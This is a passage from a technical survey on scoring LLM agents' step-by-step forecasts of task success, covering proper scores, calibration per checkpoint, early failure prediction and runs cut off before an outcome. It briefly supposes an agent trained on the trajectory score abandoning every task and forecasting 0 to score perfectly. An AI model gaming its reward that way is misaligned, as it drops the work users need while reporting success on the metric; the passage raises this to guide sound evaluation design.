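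Overconfidence alone can also cause excess movement in agents. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.95 chance of success at every step but succeeds on only 44% of its runs. Its expected movement is about 0.5, more than ten times the 0.0475 expected of an ideal forecast, and all of it comes from the final change from forecast to outcome. To test whether the agent overreacts during the run, the evaluator can leave out that final change and compare the remaining movement with the fall in uncertainty between the first and last forecasts. This version doesn't need outcome labels, so a faulty grader can't distort it.

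Random variation in the stated numbers has a similar effect. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 30 forecasts adds about 0.15 to the movement of a run, compared with at most 0.25 for an ideal forecast. Augenblick and Rabin regard noise of this size as a fault that the test should detect. Asking an agent for its forecast several times at the same point would show how much of the excess movement is noise.

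### What the movement test can miss

A forecast can pass the test without containing any information about the run, because the test only checks whether forecasts change consistently. If an agent succeeds on 40% of its tasks and forecasts 0.4 at every step, its expected movement is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, which is exactly what the test requires.

It also cannot detect errors in changes that start from 0.5, because the factor 2c − 1 is zero there. An agent that always moves from 0.5 to 0.75 should have started at 0.75, but its movement of 0.0625 equals the fall in uncertainty. For the same reason, a constant forecast of 0.5 passes regardless of the success rate.

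Opposite errors can also cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An agent with the same pattern might overreact to routine tool results and underreact to a refusal from the booking system, yet its forecast could still have the right total movement. Checking the responses to weak and strong evidence separately might reveal the problem, but an evaluator would have to sort them by the strength of the evidence rather than by the size of the agent's reaction.

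A single run can provide evidence that a forecast moves too much, but not that it moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a forecast starts at 0.5 and is updated correctly, its movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Six swings between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed this, since each adds 0.36. A forecast that rises from 0.5 to 1 in 50 equal steps has a movement of only 0.005, but it may be ideal if the forecast drops suddenly in the runs that fail.

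### The Trajectory Proper Score

Since uninformative forecasts can pass the movement test, comparing forecasters requires a score that also rewards information. In May 2026, Raghu and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) for this purpose. It scores every forecast in a run against the final outcome and takes a weighted sum:

TPS = Σₜ wₜ · S(cₜ, Y)

S is any strictly proper score, meaning that only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Examples are the Brier and log scores, with the usual sign reversed so that higher is better. The evaluator sets the weights wₜ in advance, and they are positive and add up to 1.

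The proof that honest forecasts are optimal considers one step at a time. Given the history hₜ, the outcome is 1 with probability qₜ, so the expected score for that step is highest when cₜ = qₜ. Any other forecast loses something in expectation. In the Brier version, the total expected loss compared with an ideal forecast is

Σₜ wₜ · E[(cₜ − qₜ)²]

Every term is zero or positive, so the total is zero only if the forecast is right at every step. This holds even though all the forecasts in a run share one outcome, because expected values add even when the quantities are dependent.

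The choice of S affects which mistakes count most. Besides the log and Brier versions, Raghu and colleagues test a score called Beta(2,4), which can be understood as an average over many decision thresholds. It gives the most weight to thresholds near 0.25 and about 6% as much to a threshold of 0.8. If an airline lets its agent act only when the forecast is above 0.8, this score would give little weight to errors that change whether the agent acts.

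Honest reporting is optimal only if the agent's behaviour stays fixed. An agent trained to maximise the TPS through its actions as well as its forecasts could get a perfect score by immediately abandoning every task and forecasting 0. Raghu and colleagues therefore recommend the TPS for training the part of a system that produces forecasts, but not as a reward for the agent's behaviour. They also give a version for runs cut off before the outcome is known, but it requires further assumptions.

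### What the weights decide

By default, Raghu and colleagues give early steps more weight. In a run of T steps, step t gets

wₜ = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1))

With three checkpoints, the default weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The successful airline run had forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so its squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01. The Brier version of its TPS is −0.112 with these weights, −0.087 with equal weights and −0.062 with the default weights in reverse order.

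Honest forecasts are optimal under any positive weights, but the weights can change which of two imperfect forecasters scores better. Suppose one forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.18 at all three checkpoints because it judges the task well at the start and never updates. Another starts with no information about the task but improves quickly, with errors of 0.25, 0.16 and 0.06. The first has the lower weighted average error under the default weights (0.180 against 0.188), but equal weights reduce the second's average to 0.157 and reverse the ranking.

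The choice of weights depends on when a good forecast is useful, so neither result is more correct. Raghu and colleagues suggest early weights when someone may need to intervene, equal weights when every step matters equally, and late weights when the final confidence matters most. The airline could put most of the weight on the forecast just before the cancellation, because that step can't be undone.

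Runs of different lengths cause a problem that the proof doesn't cover. In their experiments, Raghu and colleagues make the weights add up to 1 within each run, so the weight of the first step depends on how long the run turns out to be. Imagine that half of an agent's runs succeed in 5 steps, the other half fail after 20, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. The right first forecast is 0.5. With equal weights, however, the first step counts for 1/5 in a successful run and 1/20 in a failed one. The forecast with the best expected Brier version of the TPS is then

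(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 0.8

The default early weights give almost the same answer, 0.78. The score therefore rewards overconfidence whenever an agent's successful runs tend to be shorter. Raghu and colleagues note that their theorem assumes a fixed length and should be applied within each length separately. This doesn't help a forecaster that has to forecast before the length is known.

One solution is to make each weight depend only on information available at that step, such as the step number. The first forecast then has the same weight in every run, and 0.5 is again the best report. Long runs have more total weight than short ones under this rule, but that doesn't distort the incentive at any step.

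### Reducing a run to one number

Many evaluations avoid weights by summarising the whole run as one confidence value. Zhang and colleagues, who also work at Salesforce AI Research, argue that ordinary calibration metrics are poorly suited to long tasks because they separate confidence in a step from success on the task. One bad step can ruin a run in which the agent was rightly confident about all the others. They therefore calculate three summaries:

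- the last confidence, on the view that the final decision determines reliability
- the lowest confidence, on the view that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step
- the average confidence, as a measure of the overall quality of the run

They then treat the summary as the forecast for the run. Trajectory-level ECE and the trajectory-level Brier score are the ordinary ECE and Brier score, computed from this one value per run.

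The argument about weak links makes sense when each number measures confidence in a single step. But if each number is a forecast of eventual success, it should already reflect the weak steps, and the latest forecast replaces the earlier ones. Averaging the forecasts mixes current information with outdated information.

The table compares the ideal forecast from before, which moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, with two dishonest alternatives to show what can go wrong. It gives expected Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column averages the scores of the first and second forecasts.

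| Forecasts | Average scored | Lowest scored | Last scored | Both steps scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.1825 | 0.205 | 0.16 | 0.205 |
| Exaggerated second forecast: 0.5, then 1 or 0 | 0.1625 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Inflated first forecast: 1, then 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

If the evaluator scores the average, an honest forecaster that gives 0.5 and then 0.8 averages only 0.65 on runs that succeed 80% of the time. Raising the second forecast to 1 brings the average to 0.75 and improves the score. If the evaluator scores the lowest value, claiming certainty at the first step scores better than honesty because the 0.5 is no longer the minimum. Scoring the last value doesn't penalize honesty, but the first forecast then has no effect on the score. Honest forecasts are uniquely best only when the evaluator scores both steps. Raghu and colleagues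 prove these failures in general and use similar examples.

Trajectory-level ECE has the same problem. The honest forecaster's ECE is 0.15 whether it is computed from the average forecast or the lowest one, although every forecast was correct. With the inflated first forecast, the ECE computed from the lowest forecast falls to 0.

This can matter even when agents don't deliberately game the score, because a developer who tries several prompts and keeps the best-scoring one may unknowingly select distorted forecasts.

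The choice of summary can change which method looks better. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method on 140 ALFWorld games. One keeps the agent's past doubts in its memory, and the other also makes the agent reconsider actions when its confidence is low. The memory-only version was better calibrated when judged by the last confidence, with an ECE of 0.109 against 0.174, but the other was slightly better when judged by the lowest confidence, at 0.093 against 0.104.

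The best summary for ranking runs also varies. The table shows AUROCs for unadjusted stated confidence. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are Zhang and colleagues' results for a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The rest come from Raghu and colleagues, who used a different agent.

| Benchmark | Last | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
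| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
| StrategyQA | 0.752 | 0.717 | 0.684 |
| HotpotQA | 0.546 | 0.564 | 0.557 |
| τ²-bench | 0.536 | 0.628 | 0.606 |

The last confidence probably does well on ALFWorld because the agent can often see by then whether it has finished the household task. It can help decide whether to accept a completed run, but it comes too late to prevent a failure. Ranking runs well also doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. For the fuller version of Zhang and colleagues' method, the last confidence had an AUROC of 0.968 on ALFWorld but a Brier score of 0.218. The agent succeeded 74.3% of the time, so forecasting 0.743 on every run would have scored better, at 0.191.

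### Recalibration on τ²-bench

Raghu and colleagues tested how much the results of ranking and proper scoring can differ on real runs. Their agent, built on Gemma 4 31B, stated its chance of eventual success at every step of airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. They used 201 runs from 90 tasks, after excluding 77 runs that ended without a usable outcome. The agent succeeded in 44.3% of these 201 runs, but nearly all its forecasts were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00.

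To recalibrate these forecasts, they split the runs into two halves, fitted a Platt curve on each half and applied it to the other. The curves lowered forecasts of 0.90 to 0.33, 0.95 to 0.34 and 1.00 (certain success) to 0.47.

The table gives the log version of the TPS before and after recalibration, alongside the score for forecasting the overall success rate at every step. Higher values, which are closer to zero, are better. The table also includes results for two sets of questions that the agent answered by searching Wikipedia.

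| Benchmark | Runs | Raw forecast | Recalibrated forecast | Overall success rate | AUROC, raw and recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 201 | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 | 0.623, 0.611 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 | 0.556, 0.544 |
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 | 0.701, 0.709 |

On τ²-bench, recalibration improved the log score by 5.67 nats (natural-log units), about 43 times the standard error of the change. The AUROC changed by only −0.010 according to the paper's text, or −0.012 according to its table, which is about 0.3 standard errors. It changed only because the two halves had slightly different curves. In a second check, Raghu and colleagues changed the probabilities but kept their ranking fixed, and the log score still varied by 5.7 nats.

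The size of the improvement depends heavily on how they handled forecasts of exactly 1. Since a failure at 1 would have an infinite penalty, they replaced 1 with 0.999999, which has a penalty of 13.8 nats. With 0.99, the penalty would have been 4.6 nats, and a rough calculation from the published scores suggests that the improvement would have been about 1.7 nats instead of 5.67. The Brier version avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. It improved from −0.543 to −0.243, compared with −0.247 for forecasting the overall success rate.

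After recalibration, the agent's forecasts were only 0.008 nats better than a constant forecast. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because it was fitted to the same runs it was scored on. Even so, almost all the improvement came from learning how often the agent succeeds, and very little from telling successful runs from failed ones. The improvement over the constant was also small on StrategyQA, at 0.011 nats, despite an AUROC of about 0.7.

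Trajectory-level ECE would not have revealed this weakness. When Raghu and colleagues recalibrated the last confidence on τ²-bench, it had an almost perfect ECE of 0.001 but an AUROC of only 0.534. The recalibrated average confidence had a much worse ECE, 0.079, but a better AUROC, 0.604. Their Brier scores were nearly identical, at 0.239 and 0.240.

### When a ranking is enough

Some decisions depend only on how the runs rank by confidence. If an airline's staff can check 20 of the day's 200 completed rebookings, they should check the 20 with the lowest confidence, whether those values are 0.2 or 0.92. Ranking is also enough when a developer runs an agent five times on one task and submits the attempt with the highest confidence. In these cases, AUROC is a reasonable guide, although the success rate among the selected runs is a more direct measure.

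The airline can also set a threshold without calibrated probabilities if it has enough labelled runs from the same conditions. It can look for the confidence value above which successes outweigh failures and use that as the threshold. The threshold may stop working when the agent or the tasks change.

The probabilities themselves matter when the airline calculates its threshold from the harm and benefit of rebookings. The threshold is 0.8 if a botched rebooking does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the agent had the τ²-bench success rate of 0.443 and stated confidences of at least 0.90, the airline would let it act on every run and lose an average of 1.8 units per run (0.443 − 4 × 0.557). The recalibrated forecasts never exceed 0.47, so the airline would block every run and avoid the loss. The constant forecast of 0.443 would lead to the same decisions.

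Monitoring unfinished runs also requires forecasts that can be compared across steps, which a good ranking of completed runs doesn't guarantee. Suppose a supervisor can take over one of two runs, one at step 5 with a 0.7 forecast of success and one at step 25 with a 0.6 forecast. If the agent is usually overconfident early and underconfident late, the first run may be more likely to fail. An AUROC calculated separately at each step wouldn't reveal this, because it never compares forecasts from different steps.

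## Calibration early and late in a run

A supervisor who compares a run at step 5 with another at step 25 needs a forecast of 0.7 to mean the same thing at both steps. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration for a running forecast one checkpoint at a time. For each checkpoint t and each value r that the forecast takes there,

Pr(Y = 1 | cₜ = r) = r

The probability covers only the runs that reach checkpoint t. Of the airline runs with a forecast of 0.7 at step 5, 70% should succeed. The same must hold at step 25 for the smaller group of runs that get that far. Forecasts that are too high at one step can't offset forecasts that are too low at another.

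### Pooling all checkpoints

Checking every step separately takes many runs, so Lin and colleagues also propose a pooled measure, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It puts the checkpoints of all runs together and applies the ordinary ECE formula to them:

TC-ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |sₖ − mₖ|

As before, mₖ is the mean forecast in bin k, but n and nₖ now count checkpoints instead of runs, and sₖ is the share of the bin's checkpoints that come from successful runs. The evaluator must choose checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the forecast under test, such as using every step.

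This form describes the average checkpoint. It gives each checkpoint the same weight, so a run with 50 checkpoints counts ten times as much as a run with five. A run-weighted form describes the average run by giving every run the same total weight, divided among its checkpoints.

Suppose the airline agent attempts 100 rebookings and gives a forecast of 0.6 at every checkpoint. Half the runs finish before the second checkpoint, and all of them succeed. Of the other 50, 20 succeed.

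| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach it | 100 | 50 |
| Successes among them | 70 | 20 |
| Success rate | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Signed gap | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Successful runs account for 90 of the 150 checkpoints, or exactly 60%, so the checkpoint-weighted TC-ECE is 0 even though the forecast is wrong at both checkpoints. The run-weighted value is 0.1 because it gives more weight to the short, successful runs.

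As a safeguard, an evaluator can compute ECE separately for each step and report the largest value, which is never lower than the pooled ECE. But binned ECE tends to be too high in small groups, and few runs reach the late steps. The signed gap at each step needs fewer runs and shows the direction of the error, but it can miss errors that cancel within a step, so an evaluator needs both measures.

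### Three-step runs on HotpotQA

Lin and colleagues tried these measures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempted 300 questions. At each of up to six steps, it could look up an article or give its final answer. The agent also stated the probability that its final answer would be correct, and every step served as a checkpoint. Twelve runs never produced an answer and counted as failures.

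The agent succeeded on 65.7% of the questions. Its runs averaged 3.2 steps, which gave 954 checkpoints. The TC-ECE was 0.125 (95% interval 0.102 to 0.165), or 0.147 in the run-weighted form. The separate steps look quite different from each other:

| Step | Runs that reach it | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
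| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and increasingly overconfident afterwards. The signed gap was −0.096 over the first two steps and +0.286 over the last three. The difference of 0.381 (0.248 to 0.505) was positive in all 5,000 samples that Lin and colleagues drew by resampling whole runs. Over all 954 checkpoints, the signed gap averaged only +0.013. The TC-ECE is higher because many of the errors occur at different forecast values and so fall into different bins. It shows that the forecasts are miscalibrated, but not where in the run or in which direction.

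Lin and colleagues computed the separate ECE values only for steps that at least 30 runs reached, which excluded steps 5 and 6. Those two steps have the largest signed gaps, so a report that drops small groups without giving their sizes can omit the part of the run where calibration is worst.

Lin and colleagues found the same problem in a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when they repeated the test with the same questions, prompts and step limit. The model answered 71.7% of the questions correctly in an average of 2.7 steps, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice as high as in the first test. It was overconfident at every step, with a gap of +0.245 early and +0.608 late. The late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints, and its interval runs from 0.333 to 0.843. This supports the claim that the late forecasts were much too high, but the size of the error is very uncertain.

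### Fifty-step runs in ALFWorld

The household tasks in ALFWorld, with their limit of 50 steps, gave the forecasts more time to drift. The signed gaps for the task forecasts were:

| Steps | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | −0.117 (−0.180 to −0.052) | +0.301 (0.240 to 0.356) |
| 41–50 | +0.420 (0.362 to 0.480) | +0.832 (0.790 to 0.867) |
| Late minus early | +0.536 (0.456 to 0.619) | +0.530 (0.463 to 0.600) |

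One of the two models started with forecasts that were too low and the other with forecasts that were too high, but their error shifted by almost the same amount. The late forecasts were too high in all four combinations of model and task. The early forecasts were too low for the two Qwen models and too high for Gemini and Llama, so an evaluator can't assume that an agent starts out cautious. The evidence on long runs comes from two fairly small open-weight models in one simulated environment, and Lin and colleagues tested the frontier model only on the short task.

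### What late overconfidence means

A forecast can look more overconfident as a run goes on because the runs still in progress are less likely to succeed or because the agent becomes more confident without good reason. Only the first happens in the invented airline example, where the forecast stays at 0.6 and the gap moves from −0.1 to +0.2 because half of the runs succeed and leave the group.

This change in population can be very large. In ALFWorld, Llama succeeded on 31.7% of its runs, but only 11.0% of its checkpoints came from successful runs. Its runs averaged 38.3 steps, so successful runs must have averaged about 13 steps and failed runs about 50, the maximum. The vast majority of checkpoints in steps 41–50 therefore came from runs that were about to fail.

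On HotpotQA, much of the drift came from changes in the agent's forecasts. Between steps 1 and 3, the group of runs changed little and its success rate stayed between 66% and 68%, but the mean forecast rose from 0.49 to 0.84. This accounts for 0.329 of the 0.486 total rise in the signed gap. Some increase was needed to correct the underconfidence at step 1, but the mean forecast rose well past the success rate. Because 201 runs ended at step 3, most forecasts at that step accompanied a final answer, so the overconfidence there is mainly about answers the agent had already chosen.

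After step 3, the mix of runs still going matters more. Only 19 of the 55 runs that continued succeeded. The agent responded somewhat to its lack of progress, lowering its mean forecast from 0.62 at step 4 to 0.45 at step 6, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell faster, from 35% to 13%.

Llama's mean forecast rose when it should have fallen, from roughly 0.6 over the first ten steps to at least 0.83 over the last ten. The second figure is a lower bound because the mean forecast exceeded the success rate by 0.83. The two averages cover different groups of runs, so part of the increase could come from which runs remained.

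An evaluator can remove that doubt by taking all runs that reach step 41 and comparing their forecasts at steps 1 and 41. The group's success rate is the same at both points, so any change in the gap between forecast and success rate comes from the forecasts. Even an ideal forecast would be too high for this group at step 1, because nobody knew then that these runs would take so long. It should then fall towards the group's success rate. In the airline example, an ideal forecast for the 50 longer runs is 0.7 at the first checkpoint and 0.4 at the second, whereas an agent that ignored its lack of progress would stay at 0.7. This comparison shows how the agent updates its forecasts, but it isn't a calibration test because the evaluator selects the runs by what happened later.

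A forecast that stays too high is still a mistake when the population of runs changes, because the forecast should use the run's whole history, including the fact that the run is unfinished at step 41. A supervisor at the second airline checkpoint decides only about unfinished runs, and 60% of those fail. A 0.7 forecast of success would mislead the supervisor even if every action in the transcript looked sensible. To do better, the agent needs to know its step limit and roughly how long successful runs take, and a developer can put both in the prompt.

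### Why one recalibration curve leaves the late error

Fitting one recalibration curve to all checkpoints together leaves every forecast in the airline example unchanged, because the pooled success rate at a forecast of 0.6 is already 60%.

Lin and colleagues fitted such a curve to the HotpotQA forecasts by isotonic regression, which allows any shape that never falls, and applied it to runs not used in the fitting. The TC-ECE dropped from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks almost perfect. The mean recalibrated forecasts below are calculated from the published gaps and success rates.

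| Step | Mean forecast before | Mean forecast after | Success rate | Signed gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.585 | 0.657 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.659 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 0.694 | 0.680 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.608 | 0.345 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.592 | 0.276 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 0.453 | 0.547 | 0.133 | +0.414 |

Recalibration raised the average forecast at step 6, where it was already far too high. The recalibration curve adjusts each forecast based only on its value, and it is largely determined by the first three steps, which supply 90% of the checkpoints. Forecasts near 0.45 or 0.5 usually came from step 1, when the agent was underconfident, so the curve raises them. It raises a forecast of 0.45 at step 6 by the same amount, although forecasts at that step needed a large downward correction.

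A curve that also takes the step number as an input could correct the estimates both early and late in a run. But only 15 runs reached step 6, and two of them succeeded, so a developer would have to group the late steps together or assume that the correction changes smoothly from step to step.

### Sorting by the fraction of the run completed

Evaluators often divide runs into quarters instead of counting steps. This makes short and long runs easier to compare on a chart, but they can locate the quarters only after the run ends, as with Kaddour and colleagues' checkpoints. A live monitor can rely on the step number or the share of the step budget used so far.

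Grouping steps by their number and grouping them by the fraction of the run completed can give opposite results. On HotpotQA, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of its runs. Only runs with four or more steps have a step in the first quarter; the first step of a three-step run falls in the second. The first-quarter result therefore covers only the opening steps of the 55 longest runs, most of which failed. Both calculations are correct, but a monitor could not have identified those runs at the time, because their length was not yet known.

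An evaluator can keep the population fixed by reading one forecast from every run at each fraction of its length, but only if all the runs are long enough to have a step near each point. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for web research agents, using runs of at least 11 steps. The agents became less overconfident towards the end. Their mean stated confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at completion, while 31% of the runs succeeded, and the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.34. This doesn't contradict the growing late gaps on HotpotQA and in ALFWorld. *Last Step Matters* follows the same runs to their end, so its success rate can't fall, whereas the ALFWorld figures for steps 41–50 leave out every run that had already succeeded.

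### Forecasts that arrive too late

A forecast can be calibrated at every checkpoint and still be useless for preventing failures. Suppose the airline agent forecasts its overall success rate on every run until it has cancelled the old ticket, and only then starts giving lower forecasts to the runs that will fail. Its early forecasts are calibrated, but the warning comes after the step the airline most wanted to prevent. Whether a warning comes in time therefore depends on how well the forecasts distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed while the failure can still be prevented.

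Li and colleagues tested stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities at different points in a run. They used five open-weight models on three sets of hard research questions and allowed up to 80 tool calls per run. At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all of them were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far as the score raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

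Given these AUROCs, an early alarm is very weak evidence that a run will fail. If the harness flagged every run with a stated confidence below 0.8 at the halfway point, 68% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. If it applied the same rule at completion, 95% of the flagged runs would be failures, but the rule would catch only 46% of all failures.

Li and colleagues attribute this to research agents often switching from one line of search to another. For example, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador may have low confidence in its first queries and then find the right person through a different clue, so its early low confidence was about a search it later dropped. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one detected switch, and the average was 8.5. The correlation between confidence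 and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

The explanation is plausible, but this comparison doesn't prove it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has seen more evidence, so confidence might have become more accurate even without switching. TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks in which actions change files and agents switch approach less often, provides better evidence. Halfway through these runs, stated confidence from three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the result shows that early forecasts aren't always poor.

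A forecast made late in a run is still useful if the agent can start again. Li and colleagues found that restarting research runs with low final confidence gave better accuracy than making the agent reflect in the middle of a run, for a similar number of steps. Repeating a web search takes only time and money, but an airline can't restart a run after its agent has cancelled a customer's ticket.

A model's internal activations may give earlier warning of failure. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small models in a crafting game and a shopping simulation. They predicted failure from the first round. Predictors that used only token probabilities, output length and error messages were barely better than guessing in the first round and became useful around rounds 3 and 4, when more than a third of the runs had already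 finished.

Ruan and colleagues used the activations to stop runs at any of the first six rounds. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could continue to the end. A successful run has to pass every check, so if two checks each let through 98% of successes, the share that passes both can be as low as 96%. The method saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens at the 90% target, depending on the model and task, and 7% to 32% at a 97% target.

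This weakens any general claim that early failure is unpredictable, since Li and colleagues did not test activations. But the tasks in the two studies are very different, and Ruan and colleagues' runs lasted at most 20 rounds. A classifier that works in the first round may also mostly be recognising difficult tasks. In ALFWorld the signal was weak, so the method stopped few runs.

Early prediction can also shorten benchmark runs. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure, and ended a run as soon as either classifier's confidence was high enough. On three benchmarks this removed 13% to 26% of agent steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. Some of the features compare the agent's work with the reference solution, which is available in a benchmark but not in live use.

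In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a similar predictor that did not use the reference solution. It made early decisions on 2,822 of 4,989 software-repair runs from agents it had not seen in training. Only 357 of these decisions predicted failure, and 52 of those runs succeeded. Most early decisions therefore predicted success, which saves computing time but gives a supervisor few warnings. The failure predictions had a mean score of 0.96, but 85% of them were right, a signed gap of +0.106. For success predictions, the gap was only +0.019 overall but +0.186 for one agent, gpt-5-mini.

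Cao computed these gaps at the step where the predictor made its decision. This matters because a forecast can be calibrated at every checkpoint and still be overconfident when it first crosses a threshold. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and an agent gets an independent clue at each of two checkpoints that is right 80% of the time. If the agent uses only the latest clue, its forecast is either 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated at both checkpoints. Suppose also that the harness accepts a run the first time the forecast reaches 0.8. It accepts half of all runs at the first checkpoint, and 80% of those succeed. It accepts another 16% at the second, but only half of those succeed because their two clues disagree. Overall, 73% of the accepted runs succeed instead of 80%. An ideal forecast would use both clues and be 0.5 when they disagree.

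## Runs that end before the outcome is known

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome, but some runs end without one. The airline agent may use its last allowed step while the customer is still choosing a flight. It may write a tool call that the harness can't parse. A supervisor may take over just before the agent cancels the ticket. In each case, nobody learns whether the agent would have completed the rebooking.

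This can affect a large share of a benchmark. Raghu and colleagues recorded how the runs ended in their tests:

| Benchmark | Step budget | Runs | Completed | Budget ran out | Unreadable output | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 16 | 2,290 | 2,229 | 59 | 2 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 7 | 2,000 | 1,529 | 458 | 13 | 0 |
| τ²-bench | 50 | 278 | 201 | 1 | 0 | 76 |
| WebShop | 30 | 500 | 163 | 145 | 192 | 0 |

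On WebShop, an online shopping simulation, only a third of the runs produced an outcome.

### Why the cause of the stop matters

Raghu and colleagues can score a stopped run only under two independence assumptions. First, among runs of the same task, the time of the stop is unrelated to when the outcome would have become known. Second, given the run up to the stop, the stop itself adds no information about whether the run would have succeeded.

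A fixed step budget plausibly satisfies both assumptions, because the harness sets it in advance and applies it to every run regardless of how the agent is doing. However, the runs that reach the limit are long and often involve hard tasks, so dropping them leaves an easier benchmark. The assumptions only allow the evaluator to estimate the missing outcomes from what happened before the stop.

Unreadable output usually breaks the assumptions because the agent causes it, and an agent that can't write a valid tool call is probably struggling with the task as well. A crash unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut in the data centre, is as harmless to the statistics as a fixed budget. The "other" column for τ²-bench includes 70 tool errors. Raghu and colleagues excluded those runs because they had no outcome and hadn't stopped at a fixed limit.

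A monitor stops the runs that look likely to fail, so the time of the stop depends on how the run is going. If the monitor is a program that reads only the recorded history, its decision adds no information to that history. But if it stops every run with a certain kind of history, the evaluator never learns how those runs would have ended. A human supervisor may know something that isn't in the record, for example that the customer has phoned to complain.

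### When running out of steps is simply a failure

An evaluator should check that an outcome is really missing before estimating it. If the airline will deploy the agent with the same 30-step limit, a customer whose run reaches the limit does not get a new flight. So the outcome is 0, and a good forecast should have allowed for the chance of running out of steps. Lin and colleagues likewise counted HotpotQA runs without an answer as failures.

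When a run hits a limit that exists only to save the researchers money, and the deployed agent could continue past it, the outcome is missing. The same reasoning applies to runs that end because the agent's output is unreadable. Raghu and colleagues' harness gave the agent up to two chances per step to repair its output. If the deployed harness would also end the run after those chances, the run has failed.

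None of the four prompts that Raghu and colleagues published mentions a step limit, and the agent was supposed to forecast eventual success. It's therefore reasonable to treat the outcomes of runs that the budget cut short as missing when judging those forecasts. But an airline with a strict limit would need forecasts of success within that limit.

For some tasks, an evaluator can grade the work as it stands when the run stops. For example, a benchmark's tests can check the files a coding agent leaves behind. *Termination Lag* (2026), which measures how early coding agents reach a correct solution, cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that later edits can destroy a correct fix. Stopping a run can therefore preserve a success the agent would have lost.

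### Scoring the forecasts made before the stop

If the outcome really is missing, Raghu and colleagues' Trajectory Proper Score can still use the forecasts made before the stop. Let Z be the last step before the stop, and q_Z the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued from there. The score weights the success and failure scores by this chance:

Σₜ wₜ · [q_Z · S(cₜ, 1) + (1 − q_Z) · S(cₜ, 0)], for t = 1, …, Z

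Suppose the airline agent gave forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 before its budget ran out, and its chance of success from there was 0.3. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30 for the first forecast and 0.37 for the second. Honest forecasts still minimize the expected penalty because, at every earlier step, the expected value of the later chance of success equals the current chance.

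The evaluator can estimate q_Z by rerunning the agent from the stopping point, as Math-Shepherd does from each step, or by training a model on runs with known outcomes. This model has to be separate from the forecasting method under test, because otherwise the method would be scored partly against its own estimates.

Raghu and colleagues took 100 HotpotQA runs that had used all seven steps and resumed each one up to ten times. They kept the 87 runs with at least five usable continuations. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded (95% interval 15% to 33%). For 68% of the stopped runs, no continuation succeeded, but for 23% more than half did, so a substantial minority of the runs needed only a few more steps.

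### What the zero shortcut rewards

Resuming runs takes a lot of compute, so Raghu and colleagues also offer a shortcut that sets q_Z to zero, which scores every stopped run as a failure. They prove that the best forecast is then the probability that the run succeeds before the stop, instead of the probability that it eventually succeeds. If 40% of runs succeed within the budget and another 20% would succeed later, the correct forecast of eventual success is 0.6, but a forecast of 0.4 scores best under the shortcut.

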